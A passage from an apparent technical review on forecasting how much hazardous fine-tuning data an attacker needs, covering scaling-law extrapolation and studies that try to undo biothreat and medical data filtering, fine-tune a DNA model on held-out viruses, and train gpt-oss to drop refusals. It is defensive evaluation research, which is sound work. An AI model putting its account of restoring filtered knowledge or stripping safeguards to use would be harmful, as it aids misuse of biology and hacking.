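Like the Rectified Scaling Law, this formula can describe a bend inside the measured range, but runs that stop well short of the bend provide little information about it. Krajewski and colleagues compared the formula with a much simpler one, given below, on 12 benchmarks. The formula with a bend fit the smaller runs better (R² of 0.993 versus 0.986), but its predictions for larger models were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, versus 2.0 for the simpler formula. Each formula gave the better forecast on six benchmarks.

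#### How far forecasts have reached

Some forecasts of loss have been accurate far beyond the measured range. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to models of particle collisions. The fit uses 136 combinations of model size and compute, taking the best run for each from a search over training settings. The law predicted the losses of five later models with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum error of 0.66%. The largest of these models used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

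The choice of formula can affect extrapolation error as much as the distance does. *Skaling* (2026) fits several formulas to lower-compute runs from a collection of language models, then tests them on 112 of the highest-compute runs. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%. The standard "Chinchilla" formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, had an error of about 2.3%, 3.9 times as large.

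These percentages make the errors look small because they are fractions of the whole loss, including the floor. On the invented curve at 10 million tokens, 2.3% of the loss is 0.025, which is a quarter of the reducible loss. An error of that size would put the data estimate off by at least a factor of two.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The forecasts worked well across about one order of magnitude. But when they repeated the fit on separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the floor varied so much.

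The choice of fitted floor affected a comparison between two versions of the transformer. With a separate floor for each version, the one that did worse in the experiments seemed likely to overtake the other at larger sizes, but with a shared floor it stayed behind. An evaluator comparing a proxy curve with a short target curve would face the same problem if she extended both far enough.

The forecasts also depended on how thoroughly the researchers searched for good training settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable law. With 64 they found one that extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune: about 8% of settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. Searching too few settings therefore raises the measured loss most for small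 models, which tends to make the curve look too steep. The same may be true of fine-tuning on small datasets, though these experiments did not test it.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small experiments can show which of two pretraining datasets is better. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. Comparing two datasets using models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which would be better at 1 billion about 80% of the time, with about 2% of the compute. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried did better for the same compute. It is therefore easier to predict which dataset is better than to predict the size of the difference, which an evaluator also needs to know.

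Five of those eight methods missed by about 3 percentage points on average when predicting accuracy at 1 billion parameters from all the smaller models. The other three missed by 17, 42 and 65 points. The worst used a formula with separate terms for model size and data. But every model had trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so size and data always increased together, and the measurements probably couldn't separate their effects.

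The table orders the tests by how much more compute the largest held-out run used than the largest run in the fit. The compute gap for the first test is based on the published model and dataset sizes.

| Test | Quantity forecast | Distance | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues, five best methods | Accuracy | 2.3 times | 2.6 to 3.2 points |
| Magnusson and colleagues, worst method | Accuracy | 2.3 times | 65 points |
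| Krajewski and colleagues, simple formula | Accuracy | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, formula with a bend | Accuracy | up to 6.7 times | 2.5 points |
| *Predict before you train* | Loss | up to 113 times | 0.26% |

A forecast from 10,000 tokens to 10 million extrapolates by a factor of 1,000, further than any of these tests. The tests also all involve pretraining, in which researchers usually increase model size and data together, whereas an attacker fine-tuning a fixed model increases only the data. The closest test of that case is by Lin and colleagues, whose forecasts from 1/512 of a dataset correlated only moderately with the final results.

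### From loss to success at a task

#### How often scores follow loss

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave the evaluator needing to know what an attacker could do with the model. A common approach assumes that a model's score rises in a straight line as some simple transformation of its loss improves. One version is

y = a · e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x measures how well the model predicts a chosen body of text, and the other symbols are constants.

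Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this assumption on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) followed such a line closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, went up and then down, were too noisy to predict, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch. The tasks were well-known benchmarks, and the models had trained on standard datasets.

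The trend could also change with choices that seemed unimportant, such as the text used to measure loss. The researchers compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, two collections of web text and other material. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same line on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

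Differences between laboratories also affected the results. Two studies both trained models on C4 and tested them on some of the same tasks, but they used different model designs and prompts and, in one case, different numbers of answer choices. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean line in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

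The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods might raise it. The figure might be higher or lower for hazardous tasks. But an evaluator can't assume that a relationship between loss and score holds for her test just because it held for a similar test, or even for the same test with different prompts.

#### Lower loss without better translations

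The loss in those experiments came from general text. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* that measuring loss on the task itself can also fail. They pretrained models with up to 3 billion parameters on text in one or two languages, then fine-tuned them to translate. They measured both the loss on the translation task and translation quality, using scores such as BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human translation.

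When the pretraining text was half English and half French, more pretraining steadily improved both the loss and the quality of English-to-French translation. A simple formula then predicted the quality score well:

score = (log(A · D^α))^β

where D is the amount of pretraining data and the other symbols are constants. With less suitable pretraining text, such as English alone, the loss still fell steadily, but the translations sometimes stopped improving or got worse. This happened when the fine-tuning dataset was relatively small. When it was large enough, pretraining made little difference to quality.

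One likely reason for the split is that loss measures how well a model predicts each word of a correct translation, given the correct words before it. When the model generates a translation itself, it has to build on its own earlier words, including its mistakes.

Poorly matched training text and little target data are also normal in a misuse assessment. If loss on hazardous documents falls as the evaluator adds proxy data, the model may or may not be getting better at the hazardous task. Isik and colleagues recommend measuring the task score at several points during pretraining and treating an irregular trend as a sign of poorly matched data. The same check would suit proxy data if the evaluator has a safe way to grade the task.

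#### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why accuracy on them is hard to forecast. They followed the calculation for each question from the model's raw probabilities to its final mark:

1. The model gives the correct answer some probability, out of everything it could have written. This determines the loss on that answer.
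2. The grader ignores everything except the listed choices and works out what share of their combined probability belongs to the correct one.
3. The question counts as right if the correct choice has the largest share, and otherwise as wrong.

The loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability of that answer, while task scores such as accuracy also depend on the probabilities of a few particular wrong answers. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4% and that of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the model switches from the correct answer to the wrong one.

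Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute, across five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they converted that probability to a share of the total probability given to all the answer choices, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

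Averaging over many questions can reduce some of this, but a forecaster still has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change. That may be especially difficult with proxy data. Training on a related subject could make all the technical-sounding choices more likely, including the wrong ones, so the loss on the right answer would fall while accuracy stayed the same.

#### The same loss after different training data

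More recently, *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. This doesn't hold when the training data differs. The paper therefore recommends loss as a guide for improving a model's design, but not for choosing its training data.

Effective data transferred compares proxy data with target data by their effect on loss, which doesn't guarantee that models with equal loss are equally skilled. Suppose the evaluator correctly calculates that a million proxy tokens lower the loss on hazardous text as much as 10,000 target tokens do. The two resulting models could still differ in their ability to carry out the hazardous task, because one might have learned the vocabulary and style of the documents and the other the few facts that matter.

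*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network, rather than one formula for every task, to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on tasks and types of model absent from its training data. But that data came from many published models, and an evaluator has no comparable collection of models fine-tuned on hazardous data.

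#### Tasks with many steps

Many dangerous tasks involve a series of steps, all of which must go right. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. This can turn a small gain on each step into a large gain overall:

| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
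| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Increasing the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises success on a ten-step task from 11% to about 60%. An evaluator who tests steps separately and sees small gains from fine-tuning could therefore badly underestimate the gain on the whole task.

Forecasting errors grow in the same way. The better methods above mispredicted accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points. If the evaluator forecasts 90% success per step and the true rate is between 87% and 93%, the chance of completing all ten steps of a task could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. For a task with 50 steps, the range is 0.1% to 2.7%.

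Treating the steps as independent and equally difficult is a simplification. A person or an AI agent that notices a mistake can often repeat the step, which makes success more likely than the table suggests. But one very hard step can determine the result. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 12%, the whole task succeeds 11% of the time, the same as when every step succeeds 80% of the time. Proxy data that improved only the nine easy steps would make almost no difference. Target data that raised the tenth step to 60% would raise success on the whole task to 55%, although average success per step would rise by only about 5 points, from 90% to 95%.

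Repeated attempts at the whole task also matter, because an attacker who can recognise success needs only one attempt to work. Krajewski and colleagues predicted how the success rate on programming problems grows with training compute and the number of attempts. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on held-out results with more compute or more attempts than those used in the fit.

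#### When scores can be predicted

Krajewski and colleagues disagree with the view that scores are inherently unpredictable. They trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters, testing them on 12 benchmarks that covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. With a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, a formula with only two constants described the results well:

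−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy and C is training compute. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. The forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by 0.5 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

They also compared this direct approach with the usual two-stage one, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The average relative error was more than 6% for the two-stage forecasts and about 2% for the direct formula. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first stage growing in the second. But Magnusson and colleagues found the opposite, with errors of about 43% for their single-stage methods and about 6% for most of the two-stage ones. Their single-stage formulas had many more constants to fit, so the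 difference may be due more to the simplicity of the formula than to the number of stages.

OpenAI had earlier reported a similar success with GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company forecast the model's average performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

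So task scores can be predictable, and Krajewski and colleagues are clear about the conditions:

- The training data must keep the same composition. When they trained models only on C4, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.
- The model must already do clearly better than chance. They excluded runs less than 5 points above it, and found that forecasts became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another recent law with the same requirement.
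- The model's design and training method must stay the same.
- The score should be an average over many questions. Tests that mix very different abilities or require passing a threshold can show sudden jumps.
- The results cover pretraining only. Fine-tuning may need a different formula.

An evaluator can keep the model and training method fixed and choose a test with many separately graded parts. If she has target data, she can also keep its composition fixed while increasing the amount. She can't meet the first condition by training on proxy data, because the attacker will use different data.

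The need for above-chance scores is a particular problem for an inability argument, which is strongest when the model scores close to zero. A score near zero leaves almost nothing to extrapolate from, and the model could be just below the point where its score starts to rise. Magnusson and colleagues found a partial fix. On two programming benchmarks where their small models almost never succeeded, they measured the probability the models gave to a correct solution instead of counting successes. Their predictions of which training dataset would do better at 1 billion parameters had been little better than guessing, and with this change about 80% were correct. On two mathematics benchmarks, the same change made almost no difference.

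## Fine-tuning studies that bear on hazardous domains

Most of the experiments so far had harmless targets, such as Python, film reviews or heart recordings. A few safety researchers have worked much closer to the hazardous domains, and an evaluator might hope to get a data equivalent directly from their results.

Four studies are the most useful for this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed bioweapons-related biology from a language model's pretraining data and then tried to put the knowledge back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) did something similar with medicine as a harmless stand-in. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a DNA model whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. Before OpenAI released its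 open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Test | Curve or single point | Data equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biothreat-related text | Factual questions | Score against training steps | A lower bound at best |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | Loss on medical text | Loss against compute, and fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up | Yes, for medicine |
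| Wei and colleagues | Genomes of related viruses | Loss on viruses held out of training, and predictions of biological traits | Results at several numbers of steps | No, for lack of a baseline |
| Wallace and colleagues | Biology and hacking tasks, with rewards | Mostly harmless proxy tests | Before and after, plus one curve over steps | No |

### How much text it takes to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout,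 more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining.

The unfiltered model is close to an ideal baseline because it has the same design and amount of training as the filtered models. If a filtered model needed 500 million tokens of fine-tuning to reach the unfiltered model's score, the removed documents would have been worth 500 million tokens of fine-tuning data. But if the filtered models were still behind at the end of the run, as the claim of resistance suggests, the experiment gives only a lower bound on that value. The bound is only about 150 million distinct tokens, because the attack's 305 million tokens count two passes over the same text.

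This bound applies to only one method of attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their attacks show the least an adversary could achieve, since a different attack might work better. A more skilled attacker could therefore need fewer than 150 million tokens.

Training steps are also an imperfect measure of data, because they add new text only during the first pass. In the second pass, the model trains on the same text again. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model on each amount of data.

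The filter removed far more text than the attack put back. It took out about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. If these documents were of average length, they came to roughly 47 billion tokens, and the attack's distinct text was about 0.3% of that. But much of the removed text was probably harmless, because this filter only matched keywords. When the researchers ran a classifier over the flagged documents from the final stage, it cleared nearly half of them. The 0.3% therefore doesn't measure how much of the hazardous knowledge the attack restored.

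#### What the questions measure

The test asks factual multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but not itself dangerous. On the original version, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model passed 50%, so even that model, which had the relevant knowledge, scored only slightly higher on this version than always choosing the longest answer would.

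They therefore made two harder versions of the test. The first leaves out the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. The second scores each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the choices. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance before fine-tuning. Both versions give a much better measure of what a model knows, but knowing facts is only part of what an attacker needs.

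#### Unrelated text and false text

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on general encyclopedia text. The filtered models' biothreat scores did not change, but scores rose quickly in models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous material. Circuit breaking had left the knowledge in place, so almost any further training could bring it back, whereas the filtered models would have had to learn it from the new data.

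This suggests a simple check for an evaluator with no hazardous data. If fine-tuning on unrelated text raises a model's score on hazardous tasks, the model probably had the knowledge already, and an attacker may need very little data. An unchanged score would be much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge because, as in the password experiments, training in another domain can fail to reveal a hidden skill.

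Another experiment raises a concern about training on proxy data. The researchers had a language model rewrite biothreat-related documents to make them false, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models even less capable. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

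A proxy dataset could raise a hazardous test score in the same way, without teaching anything an attacker could use. An evaluator could check for this by scrambling the facts in a copy of her proxy data and training another model on that copy. If both models gain equally, the gain probably comes from vocabulary and style. If she mistook that gain for knowledge, she would overestimate how much hazardous knowledge her proxy data had supplied and underestimate how much real data could still add.

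### A slowdown measured in compute

Rathi and Radford did not have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tested removing medical knowledge while trying to keep biology. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Document filtering drops any page that a classifier judges to be medical. Token filtering targets single words or parts of words, so it can filter a medical phrase in an otherwise nonmedical page. One version, called removal, replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Another, called loss masking, lets the model read the token but doesn't train the model to predict it.

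Their main result is that token removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. They calculated these factors as follows:

1. They trained a model on filtered text with an amount of compute C_f and measured its loss on medical articles.
2. They plotted loss against compute for unfiltered models, with both on logarithmic axes.
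3. They found the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have had the same loss.
4. The slowdown is C_f / C_b.

(The paper's appendix prints this last ratio upside down, which would make the slowdown 1/7,000.)

Finding a compute equivalent means reading across a graph, as Hernandez and colleagues did to find D_T, but with compute on the horizontal axis instead of target data. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because D_T compares models of the same size and counts only text from the target domain, while a compute equivalent lets model size vary and counts the compute used to train on all the text, medical or not.

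#### Checking the figure of 7,000

The researchers trained every model with roughly the best balance of size and data for its compute, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so if both grow together, each grows as the square root of the compute. This makes it possible to work out which unfiltered models the two slowdowns refer to:

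| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest filtered model | 1.8 billion | 36 billion |
| Unfiltered match for document filtering (30 times less compute) | 330 million | 6.6 billion |
| Unfiltered match for token removal (7,000 times less compute) | 22 million | 430 million |

The match for document filtering lies well within the range of models that Rathi and Radford trained, but the match for token removal appears to fall outside it. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million parameters, and the series spans a factor of only about 900 in compute. They also list a model with 13 million parameters, but describe using it only as a classifier. The figure of 7,000 therefore probably comes from extending the unfiltered line below its lowest point. This is risky because models that small use nearly all their parameters to represent the vocabulary, and such models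 may not follow the same line as larger ones.

Even within the measured range, a compute equivalent magnifies small errors in loss, just as a data equivalent does. Suppose that loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), a slow but plausible rate. A 7,000-fold slowdown then means that the filtered model's loss is 56% higher than that of an unfiltered model with the same compute. A 5% error in the loss would change the slowdown by a factor of 2.7, so the exact slowdown is uncertain, although token removal clearly has a large effect.

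The slowdown is much smaller when measured in text. The matching unfiltered model trained on about 84 (the square root of 7,000) times fewer tokens. This ratio isn't D_T either, because the matching model is also 84 times smaller. An unfiltered model with the full 1.8 billion parameters would probably reach the same medical loss with even less text, so the ratio at a fixed size would be higher than 84.

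#### What an attacker would have to add

None of these ratios describes an attacker's costs, because he would start from the finished model and fine-tune it. Rathi and Radford measured this separately. They fine-tuned the protected models on medical text until each one's medical loss matched that of the unfiltered model, and compared the number of tokens needed. They included a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after pretraining, with a leading "unlearning" method. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the results were:

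| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

This is a true data equivalent because it expresses the medical text missing from pretraining as an amount of medical text in fine-tuning, for a model of fixed size. The researchers could measure it only because their target was harmless.

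It also differs sharply from the compute figures. Measured by compute slowdown, token removal looks about 230 times as strong as document filtering (7,000 divided by 30), but an attacker needs only about nine times as much text to undo it. As models got larger, the compute slowdown grew, while the fine-tuning needed to undo the filtering shrank as a share of pretraining. A developer who reported only the slowdown could greatly overstate how well the filter protects against fine-tuning.

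The same models could be used to study proxy data. Biology is a natural proxy for medicine, and both are safe to train on. Someone could fine-tune the medicine-filtered models on biology, measure their medical loss and compare it with the curve for medical text. This would give a complete exchange rate between biology and medical text, a pair that resembles a misuse evaluator's proxy and hazardous data. Repeating this for many pairs would show how much the rate varies.

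#### Task scores and leaks

All these figures are for loss. Rathi and Radford could test only their largest models on questions, because the smaller ones did too badly even without filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores in other subjects did not drop noticeably, except slightly in biology. They also gave much worse answers to medical questions from the public. Token-filtered models were ten times less correct according to the main text but up to twenty times less correct according to a figure caption, so the size of this effect is unclear.

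When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that a trace of Python in ordinary web text may have been worth several times its own length. The researchers also warn that models larger than theirs might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. An evaluator's estimate of D_T for a filtered model may therefore depend heavily on how much hazardous text the filter missed, which is hard for an outsider to find out.

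### Training on relatives of the target

Wei and colleagues came closest to testing proxy data in a hazardous field. They studied Evo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters that predicts DNA sequences as a language model predicts text. Its developers had kept viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of these viruses and tested it on related ones left out of the fine-tuning data, using a set of tests they call BioRiskEval.

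When the model was trained on other species from the same genus (a group of closely related species), its perplexity on a held-out species fell within 50 steps to about the level for harmless sequences it had seen in pretraining. This happened in both cases tested.

Holding out a whole genus and training on the rest of its family gave much weaker results. In one case, 1,000 steps lowered the average perplexity by about 20%, which is a drop in loss of roughly 0.22. For comparison, guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA gives a loss of 1.39. In the other case, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Published work has thus found less uplift when the training domain was further from the hazardous one.

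Calculating an exchange rate would require one more curve, for a model fine-tuned on the held-out viruses. Without it, we can't tell whether the close relatives were worth a tenth as much as the target data or nearly the same. The harmless sequences are a poor substitute for this baseline because, as with the cat genome, perplexity depends partly on how predictable a sequence is. There is also no version of Evo 2 trained on the missing viruses to use as a comparison.

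The speed of recovery seems to contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted fine-tuning for thousands of steps. The difference probably comes from the subject matter. Species in the same genus usually have very similar genomes, so a model that has learned a few of them can predict most of another. Facts about biology are much harder to predict from one another, so a model generally has to encounter each one in its training data. Filtering may therefore work better for knowledge made up of many separate facts than for knowledge that follows a pattern.

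#### How much useful ability came back

To test whether the model could predict function as well as sequence, Wei and colleagues had it rank mutations by their effects on a virus. The average correlation between its rankings and the measured effects rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. This is close to the level of a protein model trained without such a filter, but it is still very low, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings.

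The researchers got almost the same correlation, 0.159, without changing the model, by fitting a simple formula to its internal activity and using that to make the predictions. This suggests that the model already held some relevant information, but some of the success must come from fitting the formula to measured examples. The same method gave a correlation of about 0.10 with an ordinary language model that had never trained on DNA, so only around a third of the 0.159 is clearly due to what Evo 2 had learned.

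A further test measured how well the model's internal activity could predict a virus's virulence. Fine-tuning on related sequences sharply lowered the perplexity but improved the best correlation by only about 5%. Loss and useful ability also diverged in some of the translation experiments of Isik and colleagues. An evaluator who computed a data equivalent from the loss would have concluded that fine-tuning had restored a lot of ability, even though the model's internal activity predicted virulence barely better than before.

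In a plain-language summary in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe the model's predictive abilities as "too modest and unreliable" to be easily used as a weapon. They also note that their virulence data covers only one kind of virus. Their results are good evidence that filtering can fail to keep information out of a model, but weak evidence about how dangerous the recovered ability could become.

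### When the gain comes from something other than data

Wallace and colleagues made the most serious attempt to simulate a capable attacker. They used OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, and rewarded it for complying with harmful requests and for solving tasks in biology or hacking. They also let it browse the web.

In biology, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four main tests and worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 overall on a separate group of tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its High threshold for dangerous capability, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. This inability argument takes fine-tuning into account, but it still assumes that OpenAI attacked the model about as well as a real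 adversary would.

#### A curve that mostly measures refusals

The study's one curve shows the model's score on a test of long written answers rising during training from near zero to above the experts' score of about 20%. The score started near zero because the model refused to answer most of the questions, so treating the curve as a learning curve could overstate how quickly the model learned dangerous biology.

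Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. The biology training data seems to have added comparatively little. On tests of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the model still scored below experts, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill. An evaluator measuring what data adds should start the scaling curve with a model that no longer refuses and already has its tools, so that gains from those changes aren't credited to the data.

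Hacking is a cleaner comparison, because the original model never refused these tasks and browsing rarely helped. After the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, its score on the hardest exercises, which they had held back for testing, rose by less than the margin of error. In longer exercises that imitate a real network, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Most failures involved general skills such as managing time and using tools, which the original model had already practised extensively.

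This result could mean that more hacking data would not help, or that 264 exercises are too few. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and left out important skills. If the model was still in the flat early phase that Lin and colleagues found in other fine-tuning curves, a much larger dataset could produce gains that a single before-and-after comparison would not show.

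#### Counting data in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no obvious counterpart to D_F, because the model writes most of its own training text. An experimenter could measure the data by the 264 exercises, the model's attempts at them, the tokens in those attempts or the information in the rewards. If the model tried each exercise 1,000 times, it might write billions of tokens, but the pass-or-fail results would contain at most 264,000 bits, or 33 kilobytes.

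Each way of counting would give a different effective data multiplier. The number of exercises best reflects what an attacker has to collect, but it doesn't determine the result, because the attacker can get more out of the same exercises by using more compute. A data equivalent for reinforcement learning would therefore hold only for a given amount of compute. It would also apply only to tasks that a computer can grade.

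An attacker can also get better results without new data by using more compute after training. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the hardest exercises at least once. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses on his own computers, but much less so against a live system, where failures could give him away.

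#### Documents the model reads while it works

Browsing causes another difficulty because a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biothreats, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but none of the protections withstood fine-tuning combined with passages in the prompt.

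The questions were designed to be easy enough that anyone who read the passage could answer them. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person with access to the right document may not need the model. The experiment therefore shows that the models could answer questions from a passage, but it gives little evidence about whether they could combine many documents into a working plan. Still, an attacker with a private collection of hazardous material could put it in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, and a learning curve for fine-tuning doesn't measure the effect of prompting.

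#### Halving the biology data

The gpt-oss study also roughly compares two amounts of biology pretraining data. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities. After training both to stop refusing, Wallace and colleagues found that the two models did about equally well on biology tests. The researchers suggest that an attacker may not gain much from quickly adding more biology text to gpt-oss.

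The comparison is too weak to support an estimate of D_T. The two models differ in other ways, and halving a dataset has only a modest effect on most learning curves. On the invented curve from the start, it would raise the reducible loss by about 23%, which might hardly show in a test score. The comparison also concerns biology in general. OpenAI had separately filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, and the researchers say that restoring those documents might have improved the model further. A misuse evaluator most needs to know the effect of restoring them, which halving the ordinary biology text doesn't measure.

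## The inference from proxy gain to attacker gain, premise by premise

No published study appears to have used effective data transferred, or any other transfer law, to estimate what hazardous data would add to a model. Researchers have measured data equivalents for harmless stand-ins such as medicine, and the closest experiment with hazardous text gives at most a lower bound. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as open the underlying question of whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, and how much of it they would need.

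An evaluator who presents a proxy result as evidence about an attacker is therefore relying on an argument that nobody has tested as a whole. It has six premises:

1. The learning curves for the proxy and the target have the same mathematical form.
2. Their exponents and floors match, or differ by no more than a known amount.
3. Before fine-tuning, the model knows about as much of the target as of the proxy.
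4. The evaluator can put a limit on how much target data the attacker has and how good it is.
5. The attacker trains the model no better than the evaluator does.
6. A given loss corresponds to a known level of capability.

If all six hold, she can read the attacker's result off her own curve at the amount of data he is likely to have.

### The shape of the two curves

Premise 1 (a shared form) has good support. The evaluator and the attacker start from the same network and use similar training methods, and power laws with a floor have described fine-tuning on text, photographs and polymer measurements. But the curves could still differ in shape if the model already has the proxy skill and would have to learn the target one. Performance tends to jump early when fine-tuning elicits an existing skill, but it can stay flat at first when the model is learning a new one.

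Curves that look alike can still be a poor basis for numerical predictions. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuning curves of their different-sized models ran nearly parallel during training. They tried to use this to predict performance, but the predictions were too inaccurate to be worthwhile.

An evaluator can usually satisfy the premise that the proxy and the target share a form by choosing a more flexible formula. But she has to know the target's value for each constant she adds, and the shared form isn't much use without the constants.

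The best evidence for premise 2 (similar exponents and floors) comes from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who found exponents within about 13% of each other for models trained from scratch on different texts. Fine-tuning exponents have varied much more, from 0.059 to 0.228 in Barnett's experiments. Ten times as much data would cut the reducible loss by 13% at the lowest exponent and 41% at the highest.

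Safeguards may widen the difference. Rathi and Radford found that filtering slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models, and they interpret this as a smaller scaling exponent on the filtered subject. Their exponent describes pretraining compute rather than fine-tuning data, but a developer who filters the target and not the proxy may still change the slope of the target's curve without changing the proxy's.

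The premise requires only a known bound, though, and even a loose one may be enough. Suppose the evaluator has measured the model's reducible loss on the target after fine-tuning on a small sample. Suppose also that the model would become dangerous only if that loss halved, and that an attacker could collect ten times as much data. Any exponent below 0.30 would keep the attacker from halving the loss, so the evaluator wouldn't need a precise estimate. Assuming a low loss floor is cautious because it leaves more loss for the attacker to remove. When a model is already close to the threshold, bounds this loose can't show whether the attacker would reach it.

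### What the model already knows

Neighbouring subjects share textbooks, vocabulary and methods, so training on unfiltered web text may give a model about as much knowledge of a hazardous topic as of the harmless ones around it. This is the natural argument for premise 3 (comparable starting knowledge). An evaluator can partly check the premise by testing the model on both subjects before fine-tuning it.

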